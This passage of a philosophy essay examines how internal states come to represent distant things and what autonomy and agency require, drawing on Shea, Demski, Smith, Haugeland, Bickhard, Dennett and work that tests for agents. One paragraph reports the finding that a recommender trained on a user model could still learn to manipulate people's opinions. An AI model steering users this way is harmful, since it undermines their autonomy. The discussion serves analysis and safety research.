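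Frances Egan (2020) raises a deeper objection in *Content is pragmatic*. The firing correlates with flies, with small dark things and with nutritious things, and she sees nothing in the world that makes one of these correlations more direct than the others. Theorists who have described the task as getting nutrients naturally find the explanation that mentions nutrients simplest. She concludes that content is a convenient gloss on the facts, and that the explanation could do without it. Shea replies that explanatory relations are objective and that other sciences rely on them too.

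Egan is persuasive about the choice between "fly" and "flying nutritious thing", where Shea himself favours neither, but less so about "small dark thing". If all the flies in a pond were replaced with small, dark, inedible pellets, the frogs' cells would correlate with small dark things as well as before, but the frogs would starve. This difference between small dark things and flies does not depend on what theorists find simple. It is still an open question whether calling the favoured correlation "content" adds anything to describing it.

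### Many routes to one distant thing

The distality problem is the question of why an internal state refers to something distal when it also matches something proximal. In his 1986 essay *Misrepresentation*, Dretske suggested an answer that does not depend on which outcomes are good for the animal. Suppose an animal can detect a poisonous plant by its smell or its leaves, and can learn new cues. Its internal state occurs with a scent on one occasion and a pattern on the retina on another. At least when things go well, the plant is present each time the state occurs, while no single proximal event is.

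Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), gives a similar role to perceptual constancies, which are capacities to perceive a feature of a thing as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. When a person walks from three metres away to six, their image on an observer's retina shrinks to about half its height, but the person does not seem to shrink. The observer's visual system uses cues to distance to compensate, so its estimate follows the person's height rather than the image's. For Burge, such constancies distinguish perception from merely registering stimulation.

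Shea's requirement that outcomes be robust has much the same effect. His machine reaches the power source from many starting points, and a description of only its inputs and wheel movements would miss what those journeys have in common. He contrasts it with a rifle's firing pin. Each movement of the trigger goes with one movement of the pin and one explosion, so mentioning distant things adds nothing to the explanation. The thermostat is close to the firing pin because it relies only on its strip, whereas the battery meter can measure the charge through both current and voltage.

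A critic can still propose a proximal content that lists every route, such as "this scent, or that pattern, or some other cue". But the list has no fixed end if the animal can learn new cues, and the cues have little in common apart from the plant. Egan accepts that there are such patterns between internal states and distant things, but she thinks we can describe them fully by saying which state goes with which distant condition, without calling the state a representation. The argument from many routes therefore gives us a better reason to favour the distant thing over the nearby one than to think the state represents anything at all.

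### Meaning as what a symbol was optimised to reflect

Some people who work on AI safety also accept teleosemantics. In *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski (2023) holds that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The process could be evolution, learning, or a person choosing words.

This explains the asymmetry that mutual information leaves out. Either redrawing a map or moving a town's streets could make the two match better, but a mapmaker changes only the map. Similarly, someone who remarks that a friend's hair is a mess chooses the words to fit the hair. The definition fits counts and reports better than targets, such as the shop program's instruction to keep twelve cans in stock. When a reader raised this, Demski agreed that a full account must also cover states that the world is supposed to match.

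A rival theory holds that a map means whatever it fits best. If a transparent map is slid over the land until it lines up as well as possible, each mark stands for what lies beneath it, and the marks that still don't line up are false. Demski objects that many things fit each other by accident without being about each other. False beliefs also worsen the fit. A blindfolded person in Paris who believes she is in London may have a detailed picture of her surroundings that is wrong throughout. A defender could say that her many years of accurate beliefs outweigh the false ones and keep the picture matched to her real surroundings, but Demski doubts that this must always happen.

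Best-fit theories also make the meaning of each mark depend on all the others. If someone writes a love letter across a map, these theories require matching the whole sheet, including the letter, to the landscape. On Demski's view, each mark means only what it was shaped to reflect, so the letter interferes less with interpreting the map.

Lies are harder to explain on this view, because a person who says "the sun is green today" in order to deceive has not chosen those words to reflect the sun. In a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski responds that the wider community keeps words meaningful by discouraging lies and correcting misuse.

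Demski takes teleosemantics to be the same idea as reference maintenance. Both hold that a state is about a thing because some process fits the state to it, but they differ once that process has stopped. A printed map is still a map of its town fifty years later, although nobody has corrected it. Teleosemantics allows this because past optimisation is enough to give the map a meaning, while reference maintenance requires correction in the present. Teleosemantics also better explains the slow attack on the battery meter. Designers shaped the meter to reflect the battery's charge, so throughout the attack its reading was still about the charge, but wrong.

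One reader of *Teleosemantics!* suspected a regress. To find out what the concept "thermodynamics" refers to, we may have to examine the minds of the people who shaped it, then whatever shaped the concepts in those minds, and so on. The answer in the discussion was that some optimisation, such as evolution, needs no mind. This ends the regress, but it means that what a concept refers to may depend on a very long history.

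### Swampman and the copied network

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman is physically identical to a living person and behaves as that person would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. On Millikan's theory, his thoughts are about nothing. Many people find this hard to believe, because we could predict his behaviour by treating him as an ordinary person with beliefs.

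Millikan replies that what we know about human minds applies to members of a historical kind, the human species, to which Swampman does not belong. If our generalisations hold for him, they do so by accident. Shea finds this reply incomplete because some generalisations about humans do extend to Swampman, who would fall off a cliff just as other people do. Millikan therefore needs to explain why generalisations about content do not extend to him. David Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. He argues that an imaginary man does not refute a theory about actual minds, just as an imaginary liquid that behaves like water does not refute the chemistry.

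Shea's own reply begins with the simple systems his theory covers. He imagines two machines formed by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser just as reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. Neither has a history, so nothing makes catching a success or missing a failure. If a random jolt turned Catcher into Misser, we could call the result an error or a new skill. With no success or failure to explain, attributing content to either machine would serve no purpose. This changes soon after a system begins to learn from feedback. Shea therefore accepts that a system formed by chance has no content when it first appears, but not that it would still lack content after years of experience. He leaves open whether a conscious Swampman might have thoughts with content from the start.

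Demski distinguishes two ways of being optimised. Something is historically optimised if a process actually shaped it, and structurally optimised if supposing that it serves some purpose predicts its features well. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense. If that is enough for meaning, his thoughts have meaning, but so do gas atoms that happen, for an instant, to spell out "1+1=2". A commenter, James Diacoumis, tried to avoid this result by requiring parts that produce internal states and parts that use them, but not a history. Swampman has both kinds of part and the gas has neither. But without a history it is harder to say which of several possible users a state is for.

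A similar case is more realistic for neural networks, because they can be copied exactly. Suppose a company trains a network to count cans in photographs, then copies its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to another machine. The copy itself was never trained. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* still attributes functions to any device whose present form results from selection on the effects of its "ancestors". The copy meets this condition because its weights have their values as a result of what the original's weights did during training.

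Now suppose that a random number generator produces the same weights by chance. The two networks would always give the same answers, but on a historical theory only the copy's states have content. Swampman gains content with use, but the random network would not if nobody trained it further. Its weights would stay fixed, so it would learn nothing, and Shea's definition counts staying in existence as a source of function only for organisms. The network might gain a function if people kept copying it because it counted well, since Shea's evolutionary condition also covers cultural transmission.

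Anyone who thinks identical files must have identical content will prefer structure to history. But the copy's history, unlike its structure, explains why it is good at counting cans. The other network is good at it by luck. Demski would accept either choice, and notes that a case requiring a miracle seems unimportant for AI safety.

### What training would have to do

Training is a kind of learning from feedback, so these theories can apply to a network without tracing its history back to evolution. For Dretske, an internal state had to indicate the peanut before learning could put it to use. Shea relaxes this condition because, during training, a network's internal states can come to correlate with something at the same time as the network comes to rely on them. Rupert describes a learner that sorts images into two groups. Units inside it come to correspond to the images, which leads to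 correct sorting, and the resulting reward entrenches the procedure. On Shea's account, the units then represent the images.

The content of a network's states therefore depends heavily on what determined the feedback in training. Suppose engineers train the can-counting network on photographs labelled with a clerk's counts, and the clerk always counts a sealed carton as one can. Training rewards the network for doing the same. Shea's test favours the clerk's count over the number of cans, because matching the number of cans more closely would improve the network's score only where the clerk had counted correctly. The engineers meant the network to count cans, and their intention can give its output derived content about cans, but the training alone would not give its internal states that content.

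The result would be different if the network managed the shop's stock during training and its score depended on whether customers got their cans, because copying the clerk's mistake would then lower the score. If the network also had to work with different cameras, in poor light and sometimes from delivery records alone, the number of cans on the shelf, rather than any one kind of input, would explain its success.

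Even this feedback might not be enough. If the shop sold exactly twelve cans every week, a network could earn a perfect score by ordering twelve every Monday. The stock on the shelf would determine every reward, but the network would have no internal state that varied with the stock.

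## Must an autonomous agent maintain reference for itself?

A battery meter that corrects its own count does some of the work of reference maintenance, yet few people would call it an autonomous agent. The essay on reference maintenance nevertheless holds that autonomy requires this work. Its argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can act only through mechanisms that are local to it.
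2. If its actions are to add up to something coherent over long distances or times, its local states must be tied to distant things.
3. Conditions change, and these ties fail unless something compensates.
4. An autonomous system functions on its own.
5. So an autonomous system must do the compensating itself.

### Do the premises hold?

Probably nobody would dispute that action is local. The shop program may order cans from a warehouse 200 kilometres away, but all it does directly is pass characters to a mail server.

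Coherent action does not always need ties to distant things. The network that orders twelve cans every Monday keeps the shelf stocked for as long as customers buy twelve a week, even though nothing in it varies with the stock. In *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that a fixed response to an input is good enough if the world is reliable enough to make the response always right, or if a wrong response does almost no harm. The shop meets neither condition for long. If sales fall to nine cans a week, 156 unsold cans pile up in a year.

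How much drift matters depends on how long the system runs. If E is the largest error its user can accept and r is the rate at which the error grows, it can go uncorrected for a time

T = E / r

The current sensor that misses 20 milliamperes makes the meter's count drift by half a percentage point an hour. With a tolerance of 6 points, the meter needs no correction for 12 hours. A toy drone with the same battery and sensor flies for only twenty minutes, so its meter never needs correction, but the meter in a laptop left asleep for a week would be 84 points out. Some states don't drift at all, so a program that searches for large prime numbers never has to check whether the numbers have changed.

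The word "itself" raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose the shop's owner counts the cans every night and corrects the inventory file. The program sells cans without trouble, but the owner maintains the tie between file and shelf. If functioning "on its own" means functioning without such help, the program is not autonomous, and the conclusion that an autonomous agent must maintain reference for itself follows almost by definition. But if it only means that nobody steers the program from step to step, the program is autonomous and the conclusion is false.

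A defender can argue that the definition picks out a real difference. When the owner goes away for a month, the program that relied on her counts starts selling cans it does not have, while a program that checks the shelf with a camera keeps working correctly. The argument is then a prediction about what happens when outside correction stops.

But every system depends on some outside help. A delivery drone that navigates by GPS depends on ground staff who keep correcting the satellites' clocks. The essay counts working GPS satellites among the background conditions that many devices depend on. One reason to treat the satellite controllers as part of the background, but the shop's owner as a helper, is that the owner corrects this particular program's file, whereas the controllers maintain a signal that anyone can use, and the drone calculates its own position from it. Another is that a good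 drone can navigate by camera when the signal stops. Neither reason gives a sharp boundary. One could also treat the owner and the program as a single system that keeps the inventory connected to the shelf. The premises show only that some system that includes the program has to maintain that connection.

### Tracking, self-correction and ownership

People who say that a system must keep its own states tied to the world may have any of three requirements in mind. From weakest to strongest, these are tracking, self-correction and ownership. Tracking requires only that the states match the world, no matter who ensures that they do.

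| Requirement | What it demands | Thermostat | Battery meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The system's states in fact follow the things they are about | Yes, while the strip is as warm as the room | Yes, within a few points |
| Self-correction | The system detects and corrects its own errors | No | Yes for the count, no for the capacity figure or the voltage table |
| Ownership | An error counts as an error for the system, which can revise its own categories | No | No |

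A thermostat adjusts the room's temperature to meet a target, but it has no means of correcting its own reading of that temperature. If someone puts a lamp under it, its sensing strip stays warm while the room gets cold, and nothing in the thermostat can detect the error.

The battery meter corrects its own state, but only at one level. A gauge that also remeasures the battery's capacity at each full discharge corrects itself at a second level. Self-correction is therefore a matter of degree, and asking whether a system has it makes little sense without saying which errors the system can find.

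The meter owns its errors in neither of the ways listed in the table. A wrong reading may cause the laptop's user to lose an unsaved document, but it does not harm the meter. The meter also cannot reconsider what "full" and "empty" mean, because engineers fixed both. A system can have one part of ownership without the other. An animal that starves because it misjudged where the food was had something at stake, even if it could never have revised a category. A stock program might revise its categories, counting sealed cartons separately from cans because its scoring rule rewards this, with nothing at stake for the program.

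*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), a comparison of human and machine thinking, finds a similar gap in current AI systems. It credits tool-using agents with revising their plans after an error message or a failed test. Systems that automate research, by contrast, rank hypotheses within a goal somebody has given them and do not decide whether the problem was worth posing.

The argument from drift shows at most that an autonomous agent must correct its own errors. Requiring the agent to own those errors needs a separate argument, because correcting a drifting count takes a second signal and a rule for combining the two, and neither requires that anything be at stake for the agent. Requiring ownership also moves closer to autonomy in the moral sense of self-government.

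### Smith and the swapped USB stick

Brian Cantwell Smith, who places representation at a "middle distance" between rigid causal connection and no connection, gives such an argument in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes reckoning from judgment. His talk of the same year, *Reckoning and Judgment*, defines reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel. Judgment is dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation at hand.

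*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes long passages from the book that connect this distinction with reference. A reckoning system manipulates representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but it cannot itself hold them accountable to the world. A system with judgment defers to the world, knowing that its representation must change when the two disagree. The battery meter does something that looks similar when it moves its count towards the voltage estimate, but that estimate is another representation, and the meter cannot treat the battery as something distinct from its two figures.

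In Smith's example, someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer runs the command, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. Smith objects that the computer cannot detect the swap, because it has no way to distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that fitted the description a moment ago.

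An engineer could easily improve this computer. Many sticks carry a serial number, which the program could check before copying. The computer could also record that something left the slot and refuse to copy until the user confirms the new stick. These changes would catch most tricksters, and they count as self-correction. Smith could still say the program has only replaced one description with a longer one, "the stick in the drive with this serial number". A trickster who copied the serial number and swapped the sticks while the computer was off would still fool it.

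The same trickster would fool a person, so Smith cannot be requiring the ability to detect every swap. But a person who later learns of the swap understands that the file went to the wrong stick, even though the stick passed every check, and may look for the right one. For her, no set of checks defines which stick is hers. A program would come close to this if it could treat any kind of evidence, including a later email from the user, as a reason to think that its checks had picked out the wrong thing. The example does not show that a program could not be built this way. Schrier points out in a 2021 review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, that Smith does not rule out genuinely intelligent machines in principle.

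Smith adds that representation holds a system accountable to distant things through "a vast network of social practices". Receipts, labels, witnesses and other people's memories help settle which stick is whose. This is in tension with the idea that an autonomous agent maintains its references by itself, because on this account a person's ability to refer to a particular stick depends partly on other people.

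The demand that a system be able to revise its categories comes from Smith's view of what the world is like. He compares a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph that also shows the land under the water. As the London Review of Books' *insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate* retells it, the map gives each island a clear outline, while the photograph makes it hard to say where an island ends or even how many there are. The count depends on how much rock someone decides must stand above the water, and a sailor and a property lawyer may reasonably decide differently. A system that can only count islands by a rule someone gave it can miscount under that rule, but it cannot find out that the rule is unsuitable.

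Smith also says that a system must care whether it is right. For a system to take an object as an object, he writes, the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it" (quoted in Mitchell, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, 2026). He also requires the system to take itself to be a knower. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies these conditions to ChatGPT and concludes that it lacks the notion of truth, which would require it to distinguish objects from their representations and the actual from the merely possible.

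All of this concerns genuine intelligence, and Smith calls judgment the standard to which human thinking *should* aspire. A clerk who orders stock carelessly and never questions a category falls short of that standard but is still an agent, so full judgment is much too demanding as a condition for agency. The part of judgment that bears on autonomy is the narrower ability in the USB example, to treat a thing as something that one's own description may fail to pick out.

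### Haugeland on giving a damn

Smith takes the idea that errors must matter from the philosopher John Haugeland, whose best-known remark on the subject is "Computers don't give a damn". In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland argues that a state can be about a thing only if one can be right or wrong about it, in a way that depends on the thing itself. His main example is science. Theory allows only some imaginable results, so experimental results can conflict with it. Researchers then work to resolve the conflict, and someone who did not care whether theory and observation agreed could not be a scientist.

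The battery meter has a small version of this structure. Its model allows only some combinations of count and voltage, and a designer can make it reject a voltage reading that differs from the count by 65 points. Haugeland could reply that the designer, not the meter, cared about the mismatch. But then no single correction shows what caring adds. The difference would appear, if anywhere, in cases the rules don't cover. After rejecting every voltage reading for a month, the meter would keep rejecting them, whereas an engineer would begin to suspect that the count or the limit was wrong.

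Haugeland describes this further step as a deeper kind of responsibility. Ordinary responsibility means resolving conflicts within a framework, while the deeper kind means being ready to give up the whole framework if the conflicts persist. He has scientific revolutions in mind, but a smaller example could arise in the shop. Suppose the clerk's counts keep disagreeing with the sales records, even after the shelf is recounted. Eventually someone realises that the clerk has been entering each sealed carton as a single can, and the shop rewrites its stock list to give cartons and cans separate lines.

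According to Haugeland, human thought is about the world in its distinctive way only because people have this readiness, "at least sometimes and in some people". The qualification weakens the case for requiring every agent to have ownership. If a few members of a community can revise its categories on behalf of the rest, an individual who could never do so can still refer to things. Perhaps the requirement applies to communities rather than to each individual.

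Haugeland was confident that computers could not take responsibility of either kind. He says people can decide whether to follow a rule, whereas a computer cannot refuse to execute the program with the highest priority. One reply is that a person who refuses an order is just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls this "absurd, and even vile", but does not say what is wrong with it. His argument also seems to confuse what a processor can do with what the program running on it can do. A nerve cell cannot depart from its chemistry, but nobody concludes from this that people cannot refuse orders. Likewise, a processor that executes every instruction may be running a program that evaluates requests and rejects some of them. The fact that the processor executes every instruction does not settle whether such a program would be taking responsibility.

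### Bickhard on errors that a system can detect

Bickhard also thinks that an error must be an error for the system, but he explains this without appealing to commitment. His account, interactivism, starts from a puzzle about checking representations. To find out whether her representation of a desk is correct, someone has to compare it with the desk. She can only do that by looking again, which uses the same representation, so the check appears to be circular.

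Bickhard, in *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, avoids the circle by having the system compare only internal states. For instance, something in a frog's nervous system indicates that a flick of the tongue is possible now and would lead to an internal state Q, such as the state that swallowing produces. The indication can be as simple as a pointer from one state to another. If the frog flicks its tongue and Q follows, the indication was correct. If Q does not follow, the frog can register the failure without representing the fly, and then try again or do something else.

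For Bickhard, such an indication is the basic form of representation. It attributes to the environment whatever properties would make a flick lead to Q. The frog needs no description of those properties. If the environment lacks them, the indication is false, and the frog can find this out by acting.

Bickhard contrasts this with the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Fodor, on which an error is a mismatch between what triggered a state and what ought to have triggered it. The second depends on a history or on what would happen in other circumstances. The frog knows neither, so only an outside observer could make the comparison. A supporter of teleosemantics can accept this and deny that it matters. People have false beliefs that they never discover, so what makes a state false may well differ from what shows that it is false. The frog can also learn from finding its mouth empty, whichever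 theory of content is true. Bickhard's argument therefore works better as an account of self-correction than as a refutation of his rivals.

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S because people assigned them to it. Bickhard, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, argues that all codes borrow their meaning from something that already has it. The borrowing has to stop somewhere, because a code with nothing to borrow from could only stand for whatever it stands for, which gives it no meaning. On this view, a meaning that a designer or user assigns exists only for the designer or user, so a battery meter's "84%" is about the battery for the person who reads the screen but not for the meter. The meter's internal comparison of charge count and voltage comes closer to what Bickhard requires, but the meter never chooses an action because of what the action would bring about.

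In Bickhard's account, representations of objects are built from many such indications. A child can turn a toy block over, look at another side, drop it or chew it. After doing any of these, the child can still get to all the others. These possibilities also remain if the block is put in a toy box, but not if it is burned. Representing the block consists in having this stable web of expectations.

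If someone swaps the block for an identical one, all of the child's expectations are still met, so nothing in the child's dealings with the block goes wrong. Bickhard's account explains how a system can have expectations about a kind of object and discover that they are false, but it does not by itself explain reference to one particular block, which is the gap Smith's trickster exploited.

A related problem is that if swallowing a pellet produces Q just as swallowing a fly does, the frog's expectation was correct and it made no mistake. To call the strike a failure, we need a standard beyond Q. Bickhard's standard is self-maintenance, by which an outcome is good for a system if it helps keep the system in existence. The strike fails by this standard because pellets do not feed the frog, although the frog cannot tell at the time and may only be able to tell later. Bickhard points out that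 a goal can be a simple internal test, such as a threshold for blood sugar, which switches the system one way or another without representing anything. A frog full of pellets would still have low blood sugar and would keep hunting. The frog can detect from its low blood sugar that something has gone wrong, but not that the pellets were the cause.

### Simple devices and people who rely on others

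A gas boiler's controller opens the valve, fires the igniter and waits a few seconds for a signal from a flame sensor. If no signal comes, it closes the valve and tries again, and after several failures it locks itself until someone resets it. The controller selects an action, expects an internal result and changes course when that result fails to appear, which seems to be enough, by Bickhard's description, for representation and for an error that the system can detect. This may not trouble him, since he says relatively simple organisms and some robots of the 1990s already had representations of this kind.

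The boiler is a problem only for those who think reference maintenance is sufficient for autonomy. If it is merely necessary, the controller may meet this condition and fail others. The essay on reference maintenance is inconsistent on this point. It says in one place that autonomy requires reference maintenance, and in another that being autonomous *is* being robust in this way, with systems more autonomous if they can maintain reference to more distant things. The stronger claim gives the boiler controller a very small amount of autonomy. That sounds odd but is only a minor problem, because the controller would still be far less autonomous than a dog. Bickhard's appeal to self-maintenance would exclude the controller entirely, since the flame heats the house but does not help keep the controller in existence.

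People can rely on others to maintain reference and still be autonomous agents. A pilot in cloud relies on an altimeter, which works out height from air pressure. Near sea level, the pressure falls by roughly one hectopascal for every 30 feet. If the pilot flies to an airport where the pressure is ten hectopascals lower and doesn't reset the altimeter, it reads about 300 feet too high. The pilot can't measure the pressure on the ground ahead, so a controller gives the right setting over the radio. The controller therefore does an essential part of the work of tying the reading to the aircraft's height, but this clearly doesn't stop the pilot from being an autonomous agent.

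The requirement is still defensible if it concerns who manages the correction. The pilot knows that the setting goes out of date, asks for a new one, and would distrust a figure that put the aircraft below the runway. A shop program would manage its inventory in the same sense if it asked its owner for a recount whenever sales exceeded the recorded stock, but not if the owner simply corrected the file each night. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* observes that coding agents ask about some badly specified tasks but mostly guess, and that when they do ask, they leave the question for the user to answer. An agent can do that and still meet this version of the requirement, but not if it fails to notice that there is a question.

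Even so, people depend on ties that they cannot manage. A patient whose laboratory mislabelled a blood sample usually has no way to suspect it. She does not maintain the link between the printed result and her blood, but she does maintain many others, such as the link between her diary and the date of her next appointment. It therefore makes sense to judge autonomy one tie at a time. This makes "autonomous agent" a less tidy category than the original argument suggested, because there is no obvious number of ties that a system must manage to qualify.

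### What would count as caring?

Under the ownership requirement, errors must matter to the system, but none of the requirement's defenders defines "matter" precisely. Keer says she cannot tell whether Smith is describing a specific mechanism or leaving room for a future theory. David Chapman, commenting on her post, agrees with what he takes to be Smith's point, that caring about the world is a prerequisite for original reference, but adds that nobody clearly understands what such caring could be.

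An error can matter to a system in several senses, and each applies to different systems. If an error matters whenever it changes what the system does next, it matters to the boiler controller. If the system's survival must be at stake, every living thing qualifies. This fits Schrier's account of Smith, on which all living creatures have some commitment to the world and AI may lack a body to suffer the consequences of its mistakes. If caring means taking responsibility for one's categories, as in Haugeland's deeper kind, only people qualify, and not all of them all the time. Smith's requirement that a knower take itself to be a knower would also exclude most of the creatures that, according to Schrier, Smith credits with commitment, such as bacteria, which can have a great deal at stake but have no idea that they might be wrong.

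One could also doubt that performance depends on caring. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) criticises Haugeland's earlier claim that a machine could understand talk about people only if it shared their "ego involvement", roughly their personal stake in how they appear and how things go. It argues that a system might understand this involvement without simulating it, and might simulate it without having it. The same reply applies to reference, since a program might search for the right USB stick as persistently as a worried owner does without being worried. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) resists this reply by treating care and responsibility as conditions for any understanding, so that a system without them lacks the owner's skill as well as the worry. But to someone who has watched the program find the stick, this will look like a decision about how to use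 the word "understanding".

The lack of a definition makes claims about particular machines hard to test. At a memorial symposium in 2026, Mitchell said that, in her view, language models have no self for which anything is at stake. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports that the philosopher Güven Güzeldere sees such models as fulfilling Smith's critique rather than moving beyond it. Neither proposed an observation that would show their view to be wrong.

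### Does the requirement assume the agency it explains?

Saying that a system maintains its references "for itself" seems to presuppose a self with aims. According to the essay on reference maintenance, an autonomous system orients itself and takes appropriate actions, but actions are appropriate only relative to some goal. If having goals already makes something an agent, reference maintenance cannot explain what agency is.

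Bickhard's blood sugar threshold removes part of the circularity. It shows how a system can have something that works as a goal before it has any representations, so goal-directed activity can explain representation. It does not explain why a switch that responds to blood sugar has a goal and a switch that responds to a fallen tree branch has none. Bickhard again appeals to self-maintenance, but whether self-maintenance can explain the difference is a separate dispute.

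Tests for tracking and self-correction can easily avoid this circularity. Without first deciding whether the battery meter is an agent, we can draw a physical boundary around it and check which mechanisms inside detect and correct errors in the count while it operates. We can't test for ownership this way, because no boundary around the parts shows for whom an error is an error. Using ownership to decide whether a machine is an agent therefore requires already having an answer to much the same question.

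## What do accounts based on behaviour require instead?

An observer who takes Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. This doesn't require anyone to settle first for whom an error counts as an error. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's definition, on which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance is an intentional system.

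The shop program that promised six cans from an empty shelf does fairly well by this standard. If an observer assumes that the program wants to sell cans and believes it has twelve, she can predict that it will promise six and turn down an order for twenty. She doesn't have to decide whether the belief is in the language model or the inventory file. The belief is false, but that doesn't count against the program, since an observer who looked only at the empty shelf would have predicted the wrong reply.

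### Why Dennett calls the patterns real

Dennett answered the worry that beliefs might still be no more than a convenient fiction by imagining a contest between a person and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both overhear a woman on the telephone learning that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine. The person predicts at once that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction after an enormous calculation. If a closed road made the husband take another route, the Martian would have to start again, but the person's prediction would stay the same. Dennett thinks the Martian misses something objective that these physically different journeys have in common.

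His 1991 essay *Real Patterns* makes the idea more exact. A pattern in some data is real if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing every item. For example, a row of 1,000 squares might alternate between black and white, apart from three mistakes. "Alternating, except at squares 40, 212 and 761" is much shorter than a list of 1,000 colours, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, one tolerating more exceptions in exchange for a simpler description, and that there might be no further fact about which of them is right.

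The intentional stance also has to explain or predict a system's behaviour better than simpler descriptions do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three cases in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A mechanistic description of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

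### Ten junctions

A little probability theory turns this comparison into a calculation. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions with two exits each, and takes the exit on the shortest route to the storeroom at nine of them. The agent hypothesis is that the robot is heading for the storeroom and takes the right exit with probability 0.9. The device hypothesis is that the storeroom has nothing to do with it, so each exit has probability 0.5. The evidence favours the agent hypothesis by

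(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40

to 1. Each of the nine correct turns multiplies the odds by 1.8, and the wrong turn divides them by 5. An observer who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 98% sure that the robot is an agent. One who began by giving the agent hypothesis a 1% chance should give it only about 29%.

This calculation does not depend on what happens inside the robot, so the odds would be 40 to 1 whether it was consulting a map, replaying a recorded route, looking up each turn in a table or obeying somebody with a joystick.

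Orseau and colleagues do the same with many hypotheses of each kind. A device hypothesis maps a system's inputs to its outputs, while an agent hypothesis is that the system has a particular goal and usually does what is best for reaching it. They average the predictions within each group, start with even odds between the groups, and apply Bayes' rule.

They tested this on a triangle that an experimenter can move through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. A device sees only what is directly in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons) and remembers only its last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion possible rules. There are four goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are the negative logarithms of the probability each group gives to the path, so a lower score means a better prediction.

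| Path | Devices | Agents | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for device |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect one to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a system is very unlikely to get there without aiming for it, even if it takes nearly twice as long as necessary.

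### Changing what an action does

The robot's nine correct turns are weaker evidence of agency if the shortest route happens to go left at all ten junctions. The hypothesis that the robot just turns left nine times out of ten then predicts those turns exactly as well as the agent hypothesis does, and the odds fall to 1 to 1. Repeating the journey wouldn't distinguish the two hypotheses. We could test them by moving the storeroom so that the shortest route goes right, telling the robot, and seeing whether it starts turning right.

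Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use experiments of this kind to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. They contrast a firm, which would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to prices, with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but would not grow if the pipe were wider.

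Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter can now change how the world works. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should head left. If the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes the mouse slide the opposite way three times out of four, it should also head left, in order to slide right. A mouse that changes direction in both cases is choosing its direction because of where it leads. From enough experiments of this sort, an algorithm can work out which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve, provided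 that the agents choose optimally and some other assumptions hold.

The method also separates the effects a system aims at from side effects. Some engineers have proposed training content recommenders to maximise clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that the system has no reason to manipulate people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such a model to past users' behaviour. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the trained system's choices. The system would therefore be adapting to how it can influence people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

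This definition excludes an existing thermostat, which would carry on as before if someone rewired the heating to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes. The training process adapts to its environment, but the finished policy is usually frozen, as with the network that orders twelve cans every Monday whatever the sales.

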